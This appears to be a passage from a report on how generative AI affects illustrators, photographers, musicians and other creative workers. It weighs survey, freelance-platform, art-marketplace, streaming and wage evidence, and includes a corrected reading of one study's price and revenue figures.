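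AI has also changed the jobs that remain. About 62 per cent of the illustrators surveyed had received AI-made pictures in a client's brief, and clients had asked 36 per cent to copy, alter or redraw one. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that comic artists both lost jobs and took on this redrawing work.

Among illustrators who knew that AI had cost them work and could estimate the loss, more than half put it at £2,500 or more over the year, and nearly a quarter put it at £10,000 or more. The association cautions that a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets have also hurt illustrators.

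Surveys of other professions have asked different questions, so their results can't rank the professions by damage.

| Group in the UK | Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators | 2026 | 549 | 46% lost work because a client used AI |
| Photographers | Published January 2026 | About 600 | 58% lost work to AI |
| Novelists | November 2025 | 258 | 39% say AI has already reduced their income |
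| Translators | January 2024 | Some of 787 members of the Society of Authors | 36% lost work to AI |

The novelists' figure, from the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, includes losses from the other jobs that support novel-writing. The translators' figure, from Theatrefullstop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*, is out of date because translation models have improved a lot since January 2024.

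Photographers' average income rose by 10 per cent over the year even though their commissions fell, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* reports an average loss to AI of £35,000 a year, which is hard to reconcile with rising incomes unless the figure covers only photographers who lost work.

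The best-known figures for musicians and voice actors measure fears or forecasts, not actual job losses. Almost three quarters of British musicians believe unregulated generative AI threatens their living, according to the 2026 Newswav story *Nearly three quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers*. In 2024 the Australian Association of Voice Actors warned that AI endangered the jobs of 5,000 local voice actors.

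### What a self-selected survey can show

People choose whether to answer these surveys. In its survey invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators told illustrators that their answers would support campaigning and talks with government, and asked them to share the link widely. It also invited people whom AI hadn't affected, but they have less reason to answer than someone who has just lost a commission.

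About 600 of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members replied to the photographers' survey, and 58 per cent of them, or 348 people, had lost work. The share among all members would be 12 per cent if none of the other 2,400 had lost work, and 92 per cent if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but the replies alone can't narrow the range.

The rise among illustrators from 32 to 46 per cent is too large to be chance, because the margin of error with 549 replies is about 4 points either way. Part of the rise could still reflect a change in who answered.

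Illustrators can also be wrong about why a job disappeared. A client who stops replying may have used AI, hired someone cheaper or cancelled the project, and illustrators never hear about jobs that clients didn't offer to anyone. The surveys could therefore overstate or understate the losses. They are more reliable about what respondents experience directly, such as being asked to redraw an AI picture. They provide almost no evidence about open models, since a rejected illustrator rarely knows whether the client used Midjourney or a free copy of Qwen-Image.

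### Jobs on freelance platforms

Records from freelance websites avoid the problem of who chooses to answer. Researchers usually compare kinds of work that AI can do with kinds it can't, before and after a model's release. This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in exposed jobs − change in other jobs

If posts for translators fall by 30 per cent while posts for video editors fall by 10 per cent, the method attributes 20 percentage points of the fall to AI. This assumes that without AI, posts for both would have changed by the same percentage.

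The best-known studies cover 2022 and 2023, when models were much weaker than today's. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in work exposed to it on the marketplace Upwork got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 per cent less. After the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, freelancers in design and image work got about 4 per cent fewer jobs and earned 9 per cent less. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Ozge Demirci and colleagues found larger falls in job posts, of 21 per cent for writing and coding and 17 per cent for image creation.

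The results for images are less consistent than those for text. A 2023 study of Upwork by Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT reduced demand for text work but found no such effect for image work. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a paper on Kenyan freelancers, repeats Liu and colleagues' explanation that image tools were still narrow at the time.

*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, reports that high-quality freelancers also lost work, though not always by a statistically significant amount. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites suggestive evidence that top-rated freelancers were hit hardest.

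In a 2025 study, Ole Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 per cent relative to the expected trend, with the sharpest drop in short jobs. Demand rose for some skills that complement AI, such as machine learning, but clients there wanted fewer novices. A new writer who loses small jobs therefore can't count on moving easily into the growing fields.

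These studies don't cover most book contracts or editorial commissions, which rarely go through such websites. They may also understate the damage if displaced writers move into the comparison jobs, because competition then rises there too and the gap between the groups shrinks.

The image studies can't separate the effects of open and proprietary models because the main releases came within 11 weeks of each other, and clients take months to change how they buy pictures. Midjourney opened to the public on 12 July 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August, and OpenAI ended the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September. The text studies are easier to interpret because ChatGPT was proprietary and nobody could download a comparable model when it came out, so open models couldn't have caused the first fall in writing jobs.

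### When a paid model became a free download

On 3 October 2022 the American company NovelAI launched an anime-style image generator for $10 to $25 a month. Three days later, hackers published the model and its training code, so anyone with a suitable computer could run it for free.

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) used the leak to study Mihuashi, China's leading website for commissioning art. Official restrictions, language and payment problems kept most people in China away from foreign image services at the time. Baidu had launched a Chinese image generator in August 2022, although the paper also says that China had none. Its search data suggest that Chinese interest in AI painting took off only after the leak, so the leaked copy was probably the first strong anime model that many Chinese artists and clients used. Its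 owner never agreed to release it, so it was not an open-weight model in the usual sense, but it had the same effect on the price of a picture as an open-weight model.

The researchers collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023. They compared full-length drawings of anime characters, which the model drew well, with wallpapers, which it drew badly. They report that the average price of a character drawing fell by 64 per cent, while orders rose by 121 per cent and total revenue by 56 per cent.

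Those three percentages can't all be right. A 64 per cent lower price on 121 per cent more orders gives 0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80, so revenue would have fallen by a fifth. Zhang and colleagues measured the changes in logarithms and read the results as percentages, which works only for small changes. The correct conversion is:

percentage change = (e^estimate − 1) × 100

| | Estimate in logarithms | As published | Converted correctly |
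|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% |
| Number of orders | 1.21 | +121% | +235% |
| Total revenue | 0.567 | +56% | +76% |

In the corrected figures, the average price nearly halved, but clients placed more than three times as many orders, so total spending rose by three quarters.

The average price can fall without any artist taking a pay cut. Suppose clients had been ordering 20 drawings a week at 800 yuan each. If those orders continued and new clients ordered another 47 a week at 260 yuan each, the average price would fall by 47 per cent and revenue would rise by 76 per cent, as on Mihuashi. The split between types of order supports this reading. By the same conversion, the average price fell by 63 per cent for personal orders but only 9 per cent for commercial ones. The free model seems mostly to have brought in fans who wanted a cheap picture of a character.

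Artists who had joined Mihuashi before the leak won 97 per cent of the orders completed after it. So in the first months, established artists gained more than newcomers, and clients still wanted a person to take the order and make changes. This is better for artists than the bargaining formula implied for a model that clients can also download.

The study has serious limits. It ends less than five months after the leak, which gave newcomers little time to build a reputation. It uses the lowest price in the range each client offered, which may differ from what the client paid. Zhang and colleagues also have no data on how long each drawing took. An artist who earned half as much per drawing would have had to work about twice as fast to keep the same hourly pay.

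The comparison also covers only two kinds of picture, so anything else that raised demand for character drawings that autumn would look like an effect of AI. The paper reports results significant at the 1 per cent level, but no method can estimate chance error reliably from two groups. The case is useful evidence that a free model can enlarge a market for art, but not of how often that happens.

### Art-sharing and stock-image sites

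The same NovelAI model had a different effect on Pixiv, a Japanese website where artists post anime and manga pictures. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares the site's illustrators with its comic artists, whose work needs characters that look the same in every panel. By November 2022, about 22 per cent of new illustration posts were AI-generated, but only 4 per cent of comics were.

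Illustrators who didn't use AI posted 10.1 per cent fewer works as a result. The fall was 14.3 per cent among those who linked to a page selling their work, and it was especially large among the most productive 1 per cent. Viewers also bookmarked illustrations less often. Posts and bookmarks fell most for illustrators who drew characters also popular with AI users, such as those from Pokémon. The most exposed illustrators responded by avoiding the tags that AI users favoured and drawing characters from more series.

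Posts and bookmarks aren't income, but illustrators on Pixiv need attention to sell subscriptions and win commissions. The difference from Mihuashi may arise because clients there still had to hire someone, while viewers on Pixiv could look at AI pictures instead.

Fewer than 0.5 per cent of Pixiv's established creators adopted AI, so most of the people who posted AI pictures were probably newcomers. In a 2024 study of another art-sharing site, Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee found that artists who took up image generators produced 25 per cent more work, and that viewers became 50 per cent more likely to mark their pictures as favourites. Those artists chose to adopt AI, so they may already have been more ambitious than those who did not.

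Kim and colleagues treat NovelAI's paid launch as the event that changed the market, but its model leaked three days later. By July 2025, Pixiv had 359,701 posts tagged NovelAI, compared with 11,617 for Midjourney and 10,577 for DALL-E. The tags don't show whether a user paid for a subscription or ran the leaked copy, so the study can't show how many of the posts came from free use.

In the market for stock pictures, buyers gained and many sellers lost. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied a large marketplace that began to accept labelled AI images in December 2022, but kept them out of some categories, such as pictures for news use. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports the differences between the two kinds of category:

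- New images rose by 78 per cent a month and active sellers by 88 per cent, almost entirely because of AI.
- The number of artists who didn't use AI fell by 23 per cent.
- Total sales rose by 39 per cent, but buyers bought fewer images made without AI.

The quality of the remaining non-AI images improved, and Goldberg thinks the artists who left were probably the weaker ones. The study covers 3.2 million images and 62,000 sellers, so its findings are firmer than those from Mihuashi. But Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2 were all available by December 2022, and the "AI" label doesn't identify which of them a seller used.

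### Official figures on pay

American wage statistics are less alarming than the surveys. Gallup used official data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations with high and low exposure to generative AI, and found that earnings had changed similarly in both groups. Employment in some highly exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023, but the differences were modest.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' main wage survey leaves out self-employed people, including most freelance illustrators. Its figures also stop before the latest models. *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, a study of similar data, found that AI exposure affected artists' hours more clearly than their earnings. One possible reason is that artists now make more versions of each piece for the same pay, although pay may also take longer to change.

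### AI songs on Deezer

Music shows that a flood of AI work doesn't always take much of the audience. The French streaming service Deezer has published how many fully AI-generated tracks it receives:

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of new tracks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | Nearly 75,000 | 44% |
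| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | More than half on peak days |

The November figure is from Deezer (2025), the next two are from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and the last is from Deezer's October 2026 announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. AI tracks make up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Up to 85 per cent of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated by bots to collect royalties.

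AI tracks get 100 to 300 of every 10,000 streams on Deezer, and as few as 15 to 45 of those may come from real listeners. At that rate, AI songs can hardly reduce a musician's streaming income there. But Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so the share could be higher on a service that promotes them. Streaming figures also leave out the paid work most at risk, such as jingles and background music for videos, because a company that generates its own jingle doesn't upload it to Deezer.

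The figures don't show how many tracks came from local models. Deezer built its detector around the output of the big paid generators, Suno and Udio, so it may miss some songs that people make at home with ACE-Step.

### Which tools creative workers use

Estimates of how many creative workers use AI range from about one in seven to nearly nine in ten, depending on whom researchers ask. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional visual artists, mostly American, between October 2025 and January 2026, and found that 85 per cent never used generative AI in their work and 88 per cent never used it for images. Adobe found in 2025 that 86 per cent of 16,000 creators used it (cited in Woodbridge and O'Hare, *Dream Machine*, 2026).

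Both samples are skewed towards their result. Jiang and colleagues recruited mainly through one author's social network and told people that the survey was about AI's effects on work, which they admit may have attracted the angriest artists. Adobe sells AI tools, and its "creators" include many people who don't make a living from art. In a smaller Adobe survey from spring 2026, creative professionals said they used AI on more than 40 per cent of their projects. Foley (2026), in *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?*, reports that over half of creatives use AI, a figure between the extremes, and that those who can "afford to take the risk" use it more.

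Nearly all the tools people name are proprietary. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, found that 10 of the 11 in design and media used generative AI, and those it quotes mention ChatGPT Plus and Gemini. The artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues mention ChatGPT, Midjourney and Adobe Firefly. None of these surveys reports what share of creative workers run a model on their own computer, so they can't show whether local users earn more than people who pay for a service or avoid AI altogether.

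When Jiang and colleagues asked artists directly about their bargaining power, 57 per cent of those who answered said AI had reduced it and 6 per cent said AI had increased it. Most of them don't use AI at all, so this is evidence about what happens when clients have the tools. It can't show whether an illustrator with a good local model would do better.
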